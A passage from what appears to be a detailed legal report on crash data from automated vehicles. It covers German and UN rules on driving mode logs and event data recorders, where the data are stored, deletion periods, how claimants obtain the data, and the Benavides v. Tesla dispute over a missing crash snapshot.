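| How did the driver respond? | Pedals and steering in the last 5 seconds | When and how she took over | When she took over | No driver |
| What did the technical supervisor do? | No | No supervisor | No supervisor | Times of approvals, commands to the vehicle |
| How fast was the vehicle, and did it brake? | Yes, in the last 5 seconds | No | No | Speed and acceleration, at no fixed rate |
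| When and where was the crash? | No | Date and time, but no position | Position and time of handovers, requests and faults only | Yes, if the vehicle registers the accident |
| Had something failed? | Fault status of some systems | Severe failures | Technical faults of the driving system | Monitoring data and software version |
| What did the sensors perceive? | No | No | No | No |
| Why did the system act as it did? | No | No | No | No |

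An insurer can therefore usually show that the system was in control. The last two questions matter most for proving a defect, but none of these rules requires anyone to collect the data needed to answer them. The manufacturer may still hold such data on its servers.

### Collisions that trigger nothing

The 8 km/h threshold comes from the American rules on event data recorders, which were designed around airbags. Kreutner and colleagues at the Allianz Center for Technology, the insurer's research institute, argued that it excludes most of the claims motor insurers handle. An airbag fires in fewer than 3 per cent of the claims insurers settle. About 40 per cent of car accidents with material damage happen while parking or manoeuvring, generally below the threshold.

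The more serious gap is in collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. In 2016, accidents involving them accounted for 27.8 per cent of fatal accidents in Germany and 33.2 per cent of those with severe injuries. According to the paper, even fatal collisions of this kind on urban roads rarely exceed the recording threshold.

The reason is the difference in mass. If a car of mass *M* travelling at speed *v* hits a stationary person of mass *m*, and both move on together, the car loses *v* × *m* / (*M* + *m*). For a two-tonne car at 50 km/h and an 80-kilogram pedestrian, that is about 1.9 km/h. Emergency braking can take off roughly another 5.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total is about 7.2 km/h, so a collision that could easily kill the pedestrian would not reach the threshold.

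The UN regulation partly closes this gap by requiring the recorder to save data when a pedestrian protection device activates. But it does not require cars to have such a device, and a car without one may save nothing.

Light rear-end collisions can also go unrecorded. If the saloon weighs 2 tonnes and the van 2.5 tonnes, and neither is braking, the saloon has to be travelling about 14 km/h faster than the van to reach its own recorder's threshold, and about 18 km/h faster to reach the van's. A collision in slow traffic could well injure the van's driver without triggering either recorder. The saloon's driving mode recorder would still show any earlier change of control, since its recording does not depend on a crash.

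### How much more data an investigator would need

The institute tried to measure how often investigators lack data. For *Bedarf und Anforderungen für EDR automatisierter Fahrzeuge*, Gwehenberger, Braxmeier and colleagues examined 297 accidents on motorways and similar roads, taken from a random sample of about 15,000 Allianz claims from 2018. They judged that, without vehicle data, nobody could clearly establish what happened and why in 38 per cent of liability claims for property damage, 51 per cent of those for personal injury, and 62 per cent of collision claims under the policyholder's own comprehensive cover.

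For each relevant case, the researchers then judged from the claims file which of eight imaginary recorders would have been sufficient. Among the 61 personal injury cases, driving and crash data of the kind in today's American recorders would have explained 42 per cent. The case counts in the study show how this share would rise with better equipment:

- with data on the driver's steering, pedals and controls, to about 52 per cent
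- with sensor data from in front of and behind the car, to about 75 per cent
- with sensor data from all around the car, to about 84 per cent
- with a camera facing the driver, to about 97 per cent
- with cameras facing forwards and backwards, to 100 per cent

The last step mattered in cases where another driver had caused the crash and fled, because only a picture could show the number plate. All-round sensors would have helped with pile-ups. In five cases, others accused the Allianz customer of causing the crash, but the customer said a third vehicle had pushed their car into the one in front.

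These percentages reflect what experienced investigators thought would be enough, not test results. The sample is small, and Allianz would benefit from better data when it seeks recourse from manufacturers. All the cars were conventional, but Gwehenberger and colleagues treat their results as a lower limit for automated cars, because a driver who was allowed to look away cannot say much as a witness. That is plausible for disputes about events outside the car, but less convincing for the cabin camera, which made the biggest difference in comprehensive claims where a car had left the road for no clear reason. Distraction and microsleep were likely explanations in those cases. They should matter less while a computer is steering, but they become relevant again when the system asks the driver to take over.

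The study also supports a much longer recording. AHEAD, a working group of insurers, the supplier Continental, the testing company DEKRA and researchers in Ingolstadt, recommends recording from 30 seconds before the collision to 10 seconds after it. Ten seconds before the collision would have been enough to capture the vehicles that cut in and forced Allianz customers to swerve. The group wants 30 so that the recording also covers the handover between system and driver. Under Regulation No. 157, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the system begins to stop the car, so a takeover request can easily come before the period that the event data recorder covers.

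The period after the crash matters too. In one claim, a car skidded and stopped without hitting anything, and two vehicles behind it collided with each other about five to ten seconds later. A recorder that stops a quarter of a second after a trigger would not store enough data to explain the collision.

### What the system perceived, and why it acted

Even if the log proves that the saloon's system was driving when the car hit the van, the insurer still does not know what went wrong. The radar may have failed to detect the van, the software may have mistaken it for a bridge or a roadside sign, or the software may have recognised it correctly but predicted that it would accelerate.

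A driving system combines its sensor signals into a model of the surroundings, predicts how the objects in it will move, plans a path and converts that path into steering and braking commands. Kreutner and colleagues argue that raw sensor data would not be enough evidence, because the manufacturer keeps the software that interprets it secret. They want the recorder to also save the type, position, direction and speed the system assigned to each object, and the movement it calculated for that object. An expert could then compare this model with the real scene and check whether the car's commands made sense.

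Gwehenberger and colleagues point out that a list of objects, without camera images, can contain only what the software recognised. If the software overlooked the van, the van would not be on the list, and the expert could not tell from the list alone that it was missing. A person could see the van in a camera image, so the two kinds of data are most useful together.

Even both sets of data together would not fully explain why the system acted as it did. For example, they would show that it had recognised a stationary van 80 metres ahead and did not brake, but not which part of the software was responsible. That might still be enough to persuade a court that the system was defective.

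### What newer rules add

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. UN News (2026) reports that every vehicle under it must have a data storage system for automated driving.

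This recorder is meant to log more than changes of control. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises guidance from April 2026 that became the basis for an annex to the regulation. The guidance calls for time-stamped entries, for instance when the vehicle leaves the conditions its system was designed for, and a continuous series of data around a collision, including the vehicle's movements and sensor information. Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the European Commission had submitted a proposal on "detected objects" in February.

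A correction to the draft, also in GlobalAutoRegs, made visual images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The negotiators amended the data recording rules again before adopting the final version in June, so these figures may have changed. Fourteen seconds of images would answer many questions that data from today's recorders doesn't, including whether the shuttle's cameras could see the cyclist. The images would not cover a takeover request ten seconds before a crash, and they might miss a secondary collision like the one behind the skidding car.

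It is unclear how the new UN regulation will fit with German law. The AFGBV describes its list of thirteen categories as exhaustive, and the list does not include camera images. A vehicle built to the UN regulation might therefore have to record images that the German ordinance does not provide for. The German amendments of May 2026 did not settle the point because they came a month too early.

Changes to ordinary event data recorders are further off. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) summarises a draft of 27 August 2026 that would make automatic emergency braking a trigger for saving data. A car that automatically braked hard for a cyclist would save its data even if the impact was slight. The draft would also add the indicators, the estimated time to collision and the status of Level 2 driver assistance to the recorded data. Another version of the draft, also in GlobalAutoRegs, would raise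 sampling to ten readings a second, which at 95 km/h means one every 2.6 metres instead of every 13. States and industry still disagree about the sampling rates.

If the draft is adopted unchanged, countries could refuse new approvals under the older versions from 1 September 2031 but would have to keep accepting existing ones until 1 September 2033. Until then, manufacturers could keep selling new cars whose recorders may save nothing when the car hits a pedestrian.

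## Where the record is kept, and how to secure it before deletion

To get the saloon's log, the van driver's lawyer first has to find out who has it. Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to have the data passed on. It also provides that vehicles store the data, but it does not oblige any person to store them.

The first place to look is the car. According to Kleemann and Arzt (2023), in *Vertrauenswürdige IT für autonomes Fahren*, experts should be able to read the driving mode recorder through the standard diagnostic socket, so at least one copy should be in the car. The manufacturer may also have a copy on its servers, but no German rule settles whether it must keep one there.

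### An ordinance that never came

Section 63b allows the transport ministry to issue an ordinance on the design and location of the storage medium, who must store the data, and how to protect the data from unauthorised access when the car is sold. The ministry must consult the federal data protection commissioner and send the ordinance to the Bundestag before publishing it.

The public record up to the summer of 2026 shows no such ordinance. In December 2019 the Bundesregierung (2019) told the FDP parliamentary group that one was in preparation. It had not yet decided who should have to store the data and was still weighing storage inside the car against storage outside it. Kleemann and Arzt found in May 2023 that the ministry had still issued none. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages list the main German legislation on automated driving up to May 2026 and include no ordinance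 under Section 63b. The Act as amended that month, in the version from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, still contains only the power to make one.

The government pointed to the unfinished UN negotiations and also warned that national standards could create trade barriers. But about 60 states had already adopted UN Regulation No. 157 in June 2020, and it did not settle where the data should be stored. According to the *Stellungnahme zur Ausgestaltung des Fahrmodusspeichers nach § 63a StVG* (2021) by the German Road Safety Council (Deutscher Verkehrssicherheitsrat), an association that campaigns for safer roads, the regulation expressly leaves access, storage location and data protection to national or European law, so waiting longer for the UN would not have resolved the question.

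Kleemann and Arzt also point out that the government issued detailed storage rules for driverless vehicles in 2022, despite its earlier argument about international standards. They doubt that Section 63a is constitutional, partly because a law that interferes with people's control over their personal data must be specific, and Section 63a does not specify where the data must be stored.

### Why the position is clearer for driverless vehicles

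Section 1g requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store the data in the vehicle itself. The manufacturer must equip the vehicle to make this possible, explain the privacy settings in plain language, and provide software that gives the keeper choices about how the vehicle stores and transmits data.

Kleemann and Arzt question whether a keeper can meet the duty to store data, because the manufacturer decides how and where the vehicle stores it and which interfaces the vehicle has. They would have had the law require the manufacturer itself to provide the data in a readable format. Their criticism is fair, but a bus company can at least negotiate over storage before it buys a fleet of shuttles, and has much more influence than a private buyer. The German carmakers' association VDA (2021) objected that rules written for shuttles, including the keeper's duties, did not suit privately owned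 "dual-mode" cars, which a person normally drives but which can, for example, park themselves.

If the shuttle hits a cyclist, the cyclist's lawyer knows whom to ask for the log, but the van driver's lawyer has to write to several people without knowing which of them, if any, has it.

### The car, the manufacturer or a trustee

*In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (Veitas and Delaere, 2018) describes a recorder that would keep operating data confidential, intact and available after an event. Each of the three storage places under discussion in Germany is weak on at least one of these points.

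Storing the data in the car leaves them under the control of the people they concern. It also fits Section 63a(3), since a keeper can more easily arrange the transfer of data stored in his own car. But the keeper may be liable for the crash, which gives him a motive to delete or falsify the log. The log may also be lost with the car. UN Regulation No. 157 reduces this risk by requiring the data to survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's standard crash tests, and to remain readable without the main power supply. Some fires could still destroy the memory, as could scrapping the car.

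A copy on the manufacturer's server would survive the loss of the car, and the keeper could not alter it. Manufacturers have argued for their servers mainly in the wider debate about access to vehicle data. Under the "extended vehicle" model, which the European carmakers' association ACEA has promoted since 2016, cars send their data to the manufacturer, and other companies get it from there. The main argument for this model is security, because every additional company with a direct connection to a car's electronics gives attackers another way in. Manufacturers also remain responsible for their cars' safety. German law supports this point for driverless vehicles, since Section 1f requires the manufacturer to prove throughout the vehicle's operating life that its electronics are secure, and to report any tampering it finds.

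This is a good argument for letting the manufacturer run the connection to the car, but not for giving it the only copy of the evidence. Kleemann and Arzt report the concern that a manufacturer might obstruct access when the claim is against it. They think a more serious privacy problem is that the data could reveal people's movements. They also doubt that mobile coverage is good enough for constant transmission, so the car would need its own memory anyway.

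The third option, favoured particularly by insurers, is a data trustee, a neutral body that stores the data and releases them only to those entitled to them. Kleemann and Arzt ask who the trustee would be, and doubt that a large technology company or an insurer would want to minimise data collection. An insurer might also refuse to sell a policy unless the customer stored the data with the insurer's own trustee. Nobody has settled whether there would be one trustee for the whole EU or several in each country, or what security standards would apply.

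| | In the car | On the manufacturer's server | With a data trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a crash | Possible in a fire or a very severe impact | Unlikely once the car has sent the data | Unlikely once the car has sent the data |
| Tampering | The keeper has the car and may have a motive | The manufacturer has the data and may have a motive | Low risk if the trustee has no stake in the claim |
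| Privacy | Location data stay in the car | The manufacturer could trace journeys | The trustee could trace journeys unless the law and the design prevent it |
| Access | Requires the car, suitable equipment and usually the keeper's help | Technically easy, but the manufacturer may resist | Easy if there are clear rules on who is entitled |

### What the Road Safety Council and the ADAC want

The German Road Safety Council wants the car to save the log in a crash-proof memory and then send it to a neutral store outside the car as soon as possible. After a successful transfer, the copy in the car would have to be deleted before the car changes keepers. An independent trustee would control access to the outside copy. The trustee could have no economic interest in the data and no potential liability for a crash, which rules out manufacturers and, on a natural reading, motor insurers too.

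The Council also wants inspectors to check the recorder and its software during the regular roadworthiness test. This would help them find failed recorders before a crash, when there would be no data to recover regardless of where it was meant to be stored.

The Deutscher Verkehrssicherheitsrat argues that storing the data with a potential opponent is unsuitable, even for a short time. Taken strictly, this would also rule out the car's own memory, because the keeper has the car and is a potential opponent. The proposal therefore depends on good protection against tampering and a fast transfer. Connected cars usually communicate through the manufacturer's systems, so the proposal also needs a transmission route on which the manufacturer cannot alter the log.

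*Datenspeicherung über automatisierten Fahrbetrieb gesetzlich regeln* (2024), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register (Lobbyregister), still listed the Council's proposal as a current demand on 26 June 2026, six weeks after the latest amendment to the Act.

The ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, had already made a similar proposal in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019), which calls for storage both in the car and with an independent trustee. Two copies would make tampering harder, and one would remain if the owner sold the car or the crash destroyed it. The club mainly wants drivers to be able to clear themselves of traffic offences that the system committed. It also argues that storage in the car alone would be expensive, because someone would have to pay an expert or a garage to read the data.

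Two copies of the log, held by different parties, would be best for a claimant because an expert could compare them. But the trustee would then receive the times and places of handovers from every car, although very few of those cars would crash. A system that sent the log only after a collision would collect less data, but it would miss accidents that the car did not detect.

### Six months, three years and the gap in 2030

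Section 63a(4) requires data in the driving-mode record to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was involved in an event covered by the keeper's strict liability.

In practice, the log will be kept for three years rather than six months only if a person or the system registers that there was an accident. An automatic deletion routine could check the log for a detected collision. But German courts can also hold a keeper liable for an accident without contact, for example if the saloon drifts towards the next lane and a motorcyclist falls while avoiding it. The saloon may not register a collision, so the routine could delete the log after six months even though the law requires three years.

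Suppose the saloon hits the van on 10 January 2027. If the three years run from the crash, the log is due for deletion on 10 January 2030. Section 14 of the Road Traffic Act applies the Civil Code's limitation rules for torts to the van driver's claim. Section 195 of the Code sets a limitation period of three years. Under Section 199, it starts at the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant knew, or was grossly negligent in not knowing, the relevant facts and whom to sue. If the van driver knows them in 2027, the period expires at the end of 31 December 2030, so he could still sue for almost a year after the log was due for deletion.

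The gap depends on the date of the crash. After a crash on 30 December 2027, it would be one day, but it can also be much longer than a year because negotiations suspend the limitation period. Reporting the claim to the motor insurer also suspends it, until the insurer gives its decision in writing. A dispute over lifelong care can easily take years, but Section 63a(4) does not extend the storage period for such disputes.

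Under the old Product Liability Act, the three-year period starts on the day the claimant knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer, rather than at the end of that year. If the woman learned of all three on the day of the crash, her claim under that Act would expire just as the log was due for deletion. She is more likely to learn of the defect later, perhaps from the log itself.

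Some points about deletion remain open or disputed:

- **The start of the period.** The Act does not say whether the three years run from the crash or from each entry. This makes no practical difference for a takeover request ten seconds before the impact, but it could matter for a fault that the system recorded weeks earlier.
- **Minimum or maximum.** Kleemann and Arzt treat the maximum storage period as a minimum too, and the Road Safety Council agrees. If it were only a maximum, a keeper who wiped the log the day after the crash would not breach this provision.
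- **The length.** Kleemann and Arzt consider the storage periods disproportionate on privacy grounds. For a claimant, three years can be too short.
- **Pending claims.** General data protection law allows people to keep data they need for legal claims. The Act does not make clear whether this overrides its own deletion date.

The privacy objection applies more strongly to the six-month period, because that period affects everyone who uses the system. After a crash, linking deletion to the limitation period would make more sense. Section 1g(7) already does this for people who obtain data from a driverless vehicle's keeper. They must delete the data once they no longer need them for the claim, and no later than when the claim becomes time-barred. Section 1g sets no deletion date for the keeper's own copy.

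### Securing the record after a crash

The cheapest first step is a written demand to preserve the data. The van driver's lawyer should send it within days to the saloon's keeper, the insurer, the manufacturer and any garage or leasing company that has the car. It should give the registration number, the vehicle identification number if known, and the time and place of the crash. It should ask the recipients to preserve the driving-mode log, the event data recorder's file and any server data, and to say which of these they hold. Preserving the server data is especially urgent because Section 63a(4) does not require a manufacturer to keep camera images or sensor recordings.

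The letter makes a later deletion harder to excuse, but it can't prevent one, and German law has no general equivalent of the American duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. If an opponent culpably destroys evidence that the claimant needs, a court can ease the claimant's burden of proof. This is little help if a scrapyard destroys the car or the manufacturer deletes the log on the date the Act prescribes.

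The woman in the saloon can also use data protection law, because the log contains her personal data. Under Article 18 of the General Data Protection Regulation, she can ask whoever controls the data to keep it if she needs it for a legal claim. Again, it is uncertain whether her request would override the deletion date in Section 63a.

**Keeping the wreck** protects the data in the car, but the van driver has no right to decide what happens to someone else's saloon. After a total loss, its owner will usually want to sell the wreck quickly to recover its remaining value and avoid storage charges. Kleemann and Arzt note that the keeper of a leased or rented car may also lack actual control of it. Even a repair can destroy evidence, because the event data recorder is usually part of the airbag control unit, which a garage may replace and throw away after the airbags have fired. The lawyer should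 therefore ask for the old unit as well as the car.

Having an expert copy the data early is often better than storing a wreck for years. The claimant can keep the copy for as long as the claim requires, which also solves the 2030 gap. The readout can fail for technical reasons. The German federal government reported in 2019 that commercial tools for event data recorders varied greatly in the models they could read, and that a crash could damage the recorder. At the time, the Federal Criminal Police Office needed an average of ten working days for each examination of vehicle data. If one side's expert works alone, the other side may also dispute the data's authenticity, so it is sensible to invite them and to document every step.

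If the keeper refuses, the claimant can apply for **independent evidence proceedings** (selbständiges Beweisverfahren) under Section 485 of the Code of Civil Procedure. A court can order an inspection or an expert report before any lawsuit, particularly if the evidence might otherwise be lost, for example because the data is due to be deleted or the car is due to be sold. In an emergency, the local court where the car is located can act. The findings can be used in a later lawsuit, and serving the application on the opponent suspends the limitation period.

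These proceedings are less suitable if nobody knows where the data are, because the claimant must identify the facts to be proved and the evidence for them, which rules out a general search of the manufacturer's servers. The owner may also be able to sell the car before the court acts. The claimant can ask for an interim injunction against the sale or deletion, but must then show urgency and a right that needs protection.

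If the car is sold after a crash, it is also unclear who must arrange the transfer of the data. Section 63a(3) refers only to "the keeper", and the Act does not say whether this means the keeper at the time of the crash or the buyer. The earlier keeper may no longer have access to the car, and the buyer has no interest in a dispute about an accident before the purchase. Resetting the car to its factory settings would protect the seller's privacy, but the Road Safety Council considers this impossible for data that the law still requires the car to keep. If the car goes to a buyer abroad or a scrapyard, a copy on a server may be the only one left.

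A repaired car that goes back on the road can also overwrite its log. If 2,500 entries last about six months, as one state assumed, a car would need room for about 15,000 to cover three years. Under UN Regulation No. 157, overwriting must respect the applicable rules on data availability, so a claimant can argue that the car must keep its crash entries. But there is no minimum memory size, so a lawyer should not rely on this protection. If the saloon is back on the road by February 2027, its log of the crash could be overwritten by August.

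The event data recorder has no comparable three-year rule. If the collision with the van was too light for the recorder to lock the file, three more bumps above the threshold could erase it.

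## How claimants, insurers and authorities obtain the record

A preservation letter may stop people from deleting the saloon's data, but it does not entitle the van driver's lawyer to see that data. For that, the lawyer needs a legal right or a court order, and most of these cover only part of the evidence.

| Route | Who can ask | Who has to respond | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StVG Section 63a(3) | Anyone who needs the data for a claim arising from the crash | Keeper | Driving mode log |
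| StVG Section 1g(7) | The same people, if the vehicle is driverless | Keeper | The thirteen categories of stored data |
| StVG Section 63a(2) | Authorities that punish traffic offences | The Act names nobody | Driving mode log |
| Seizure in criminal proceedings | Prosecutors and police | Whoever has the evidence | Any recorder, control unit or server data |
| GDPR Article 15 | The person whose data they are | Whoever controls the data | Personal data only |
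| Order by a civil court | A party to the lawsuit | The opponent or a third party | Records and objects that the applicant can identify |
| New product liability rules | Someone suing over a defective product | The defendant, usually the manufacturer | Relevant evidence, including server data |

### Asking the keeper

Section 63a(3) of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909, as amended in May 2026) sets two conditions for transferring the data to a third party. The car must have been involved in an event covered by the keeper's strict liability, and the third party must need the data to bring, settle or resist a legal claim connected with that event. The keeper may pass on only as much as that purpose requires. For the collision with the van, this means the entries from the minutes around the crash, not six months of the woman's journeys.

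The wording is not limited to claims against the keeper. The van driver can use it, and on a natural reading his health insurer can too, since it takes over his claim for the treatment it has paid for. The law professor Hoeren, in *Ein Treuhandmodell für Autodaten* (2018), also counts the driver as a third party unless she is making or facing the claim as keeper. If the saloon is a company car, the woman can therefore ask her employer for the log to clear herself.

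The saloon's motor insurer can also use the provision, but section 31 of the Insurance Contract Act gives it an easier route. That section lets an insurer require its own customer to provide the information it needs to establish what happened.

The Act does not set a standard of proof for the request. Hoeren considers it enough for the claimant to make his need for the record credible (Glaubhaftmachung), which requires less than full proof and can include a sworn statement. The claimant's lawyer should give the time and place of the crash and the police reference number, and explain why it matters who was in control.

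As Hoeren reports, the legal scholars Wagner and Goebele argued in 2017 that an injured party does not need the log for a strict liability claim, although it may help with other claims, such as one for negligence under Section 823 of the Civil Code. A keeper could therefore refuse a request that mentions only strict liability. If the higher cap, the driver's negligence or a claim against the manufacturer depends on the log, the van driver's lawyer should say so in the request.

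If the keeper still refuses, the van driver can sue for the log, either separately or together with his claim for damages. A court can enforce such a judgment with a penalty of up to 25,000 euros, but not if the keeper cannot get the data.

### Keepers who cannot reach the data

Critics of Section 63a(3) think that many keepers cannot access the data they are required to pass on. Schmid and Wessels, cited by Hoeren, objected that the duty applies even to keepers with no practical or legal access. Wagner and Goebele pointed out that a keeper can pass on data only if he controls the memory that holds them.

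Hoeren goes further and argues that the keeper of such a car normally has no control over its data and no right to demand them from the manufacturer, so Section 63a(3) can apply to no one. He was equally critical of a recommendation by the 2018 Verkehrsgerichtstag, an annual conference on traffic law. Its working group wanted an independent third party to receive a copy of the log, but still wanted only the keeper to be obliged to provide the information.

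Schmid and Wessels also thought it excessive to make keepers judge whether a request is justified. A keeper who sends the log to someone not entitled to it may face a claim under data protection law, and one who refuses a justified request may lose a lawsuit. The Bundesrat had asked the government to reconsider how far claimants must substantiate their requests, but according to Hoeren the legislature did not take this up.

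Both objections have reasonable replies. The Act requires the keeper to arrange the transfer (veranlassen), not to extract the data herself. If the car contains a copy that experts can read through the diagnostic socket, as Kleemann and Arzt expect, she can meet her duty by letting an expert connect to the socket. She can also ask her motor insurer to check the request, since the insurer is already handling the claim. However, the insurer has its own interest in the outcome, and an expert cannot read the data from a car that the keeper has returned to a leasing company or sold for scrap.

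Hoeren was right that the Road Traffic Act gives the keeper no claim against the manufacturer, and the 2026 amendment did not add one. Other laws now partly fill this gap. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, shortly after his article appeared. Article 15 lets people demand a copy of their personal data from whoever controls the data. The controller must normally respond within a month, and the first copy is free. In a 2023 case about a dental patient's records, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people do not have to give reasons for such a request, even if they want the copy for a lawsuit.

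The woman in the saloon can therefore write to the manufacturer herself. The manufacturer may reply that it cannot tell who was driving, and she would then have to provide evidence that she was. The van driver may have a similar right to images that show him, if the manufacturer can identify him in them. A company that keeps a fleet cannot use Article 15, which protects only natural persons. Since September 2025, however, the EU Data Act has given users of connected products, including companies, a separate right of access.

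Hoeren's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2018, but these rights help the keeper and the driver more than the van driver. If the only copy is on a server, he has to persuade the keeper to ask the manufacturer for data that may increase her liability. The ministry could simplify this by using its power under Section 63b to make the manufacturer responsible for storing the log. Giving claimants a direct right against the manufacturer, however, would probably require changing the Act.

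### Driverless vehicles

Section 1g(7) lets third parties demand information (Auskunft) about the stored data from the keeper of a driverless shuttle, on the same conditions as for a car with a driver. The provision also requires recipients to delete "the data", which suggests that they are entitled to the data itself and not just a written summary from the operator. A cyclist's lawyer should therefore ask for the file in the formats set out in the 2022 ordinance.

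Recipients may use the data only for claims arising from the accident. A lawyer, for example, could not give the file to a journalist or use it in another client's dispute with the same operator. Recipients must also delete the data afterwards. Section 63a(3) contains no equivalent duty, although Hoeren notes that the Bundesrat had asked for clarity on this in 2017.

The technical supervisor can also use Section 1g(7). If the cyclist sues her personally, the times of her approvals and the delay on the connection may be her best defence.

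The keeper of a shuttle is also more likely to be able to get the data, because the manufacturer must equip the vehicle so that the keeper can store it. The Act does not expressly let the keeper sue a manufacturer that fails to do so, but a bus company can include that right in its purchase contract.

### Traffic authorities and prosecutors

Suppose a camera on an autobahn bridge records a car following a lorry too closely, and its driver says that the automated system was controlling the distance. Section 63a(2) allows the authority responsible for punishing traffic offences to request, store and use the log. The authority may receive only the data it needs to establish who was in control in the case it is investigating, so it cannot ask for the whole log to look for other offences. Hoeren attributes this restriction mainly to pressure from the German lawyers' association.

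Section 63a(2) permits a transfer but does not require one. If the log would clear the driver, she will probably want the authority to have it. Otherwise the authority must rely on its general powers of investigation. These are largely the same as a prosecutor's, but seizing a car over a small fine would often be disproportionate.

Prosecutors have more scope to obtain the record when a crash may involve negligent bodily injury or negligent homicide. Under Sections 94 and 98 of the Code of Criminal Procedure (Strafprozessordnung, StPO), they can seize control units and data as evidence. A judge normally has to order the seizure, but in urgent cases prosecutors and certain police officers can do so. Section 95 requires people who have the evidence to hand it over on request. Suspects are exempt from this duty but must tolerate a seizure.

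Other provisions of the Act suggest that prosecutors have access to the driving mode log, though a defence lawyer might argue otherwise because Section 63a(2) mentions only the authorities that punish traffic offences. Sections 63f and 63g, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, expressly prohibit the seizure of certain data collected for accident research and parking checks. Section 63a contains no such prohibition, and it leaves the general rules on processing personal data unaffected.

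The criminal file may be the van driver's cheapest source of evidence. His lawyer can inspect it under Section 406e of the Code if the driver has a legitimate interest, such as a claim for damages, and insurers can apply through a lawyer under Section 475. Prosecutors can refuse, for example if the accused's interests outweigh the applicant's. They also drop many minor injury cases without having the recorder read, and the van driver cannot force them to commission a readout.

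### Access to the event data recorder

Section 63a(3) covers only the data listed in Section 63a(1), so it does not entitle the van driver to the speed and braking data in the saloon's event data recorder. The Road Traffic Act gives crash victims no separate right to that data. The driver can have the van's recorder read if the van's owner agrees. To have the saloon's recorder read, he needs a court order or the consent of the person entitled to make decisions about the saloon.

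Reading out the data is straightforward if the car is reasonably intact, because Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545 provides for access through the standard diagnostic port. If the crash has destroyed the port or its wiring, an expert may be able to connect directly to the control unit.

Under Article 6 of the General Safety Regulation, national authorities may receive the recorder's data only for accident research and analysis, including type approval, and only in compliance with the GDPR. The data must also be anonymous. In court, a keeper could argue that the EU legislature wanted an anonymous research tool, and that using the data against her would defeat this purpose.

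That argument is probably wrong for civil claims. Article 6 sets requirements for the recorder's design and limits what authorities can receive. It does not mention an owner who has her own car read, or a claimant who has her permission. Even if a civil court that orders the readout counts as a national authority, an expert's reconstruction of the crash is still accident analysis in the ordinary sense. The restriction is harder to dismiss in criminal cases, because a prosecutor is clearly a national authority and wants the data in order to punish someone.

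A German civil court would not automatically ignore data from a readout that broke data protection rules. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice considered footage from a dashcam that had recorded continuously, in breach of data protection law. It held that a court could still use the footage to decide who had caused a collision, after weighing the driver's privacy against the other side's interest in proving his claim. Event data are less intrusive than video of other road users, so a court would probably admit them too.

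### What a German civil court can order

A court hearing the van driver's claim can order a party or a third party to produce evidence. Section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure (Zivilprozessordnung, ZPO) covers documents and other records that a party has referred to. Section 144 covers objects for inspection or expert examination, which can include a control unit or an electronic file.

The court has discretion, and it will not order a search for evidence that may not exist. A request for the saloon's driving mode log between 13:55 and 14:10 on the day of the crash is specific enough, but one for everything the manufacturer knows about faults in the system probably is not.

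A third party can refuse to produce evidence if producing it would be unreasonable, or if the third party could refuse to testify on the subject, for example because the testimony would reveal a trade secret. If the van driver sues only the keeper and her insurer, the manufacturer is a third party and can use this protection. The protection is weaker if the manufacturer is a defendant. Since April 2025, German courts have been able to order the parties in any civil case to keep trade secrets confidential, so there is less reason to withhold the evidence altogether.

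Courts can fine third parties that refuse to cooperate without good reason. When a party to the case refuses, courts usually draw conclusions about the facts from the refusal. Under Section 371, if the keeper prevents a reasonable inspection of her car's control unit, the court can treat the van driver's claims about its contents as proven.

German courts can also require a party to explain facts that only it can know. This is called the secondary burden of explanation (sekundäre Darlegungslast). If the van driver has concrete grounds for saying that the system failed to detect the van, the manufacturer may have to give its own detailed account. If the manufacturer simply denies the allegation, the court can treat the allegation as admitted. The Federal Court of Justice applied this duty to Volkswagen in its 2020 judgment on manipulated diesel engines, where the company had to explain what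 its management had known. However, the duty does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to hand over its files, and the manufacturer's account may be mistaken.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American case shows how hard it can be to get crash data from a manufacturer, even where courts have much stronger powers to order disclosure than German courts do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a Level 2 driver assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for his phone and went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was standing beside it.

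Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. The most important evidence was a "snapshot", a data package that the car's Autopilot computer compiles after a crash and sends to the company. Tesla can use it to make an augmented video of what the system detected, processed and commanded. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the dispute over this file.

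The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found diagnostic logs and footage from the forward-facing camera, but said it had no snapshot. It had searched its servers using identifiers for the car's computer and the journey, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further log data and augmented videos that existed. The parties could not agree on how to put his instruction in writing, and at another hearing in May Tesla again said it had no more log data.

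The car's own copy might have settled the matter much earlier. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (2025) that a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre about two months after the crash. A technician gave him a thumb drive of data but said the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence that contradicted it. An expert for the plaintiffs explained that switching the computer on could start automatic processes, such as software updates, that put the snapshot at risk.

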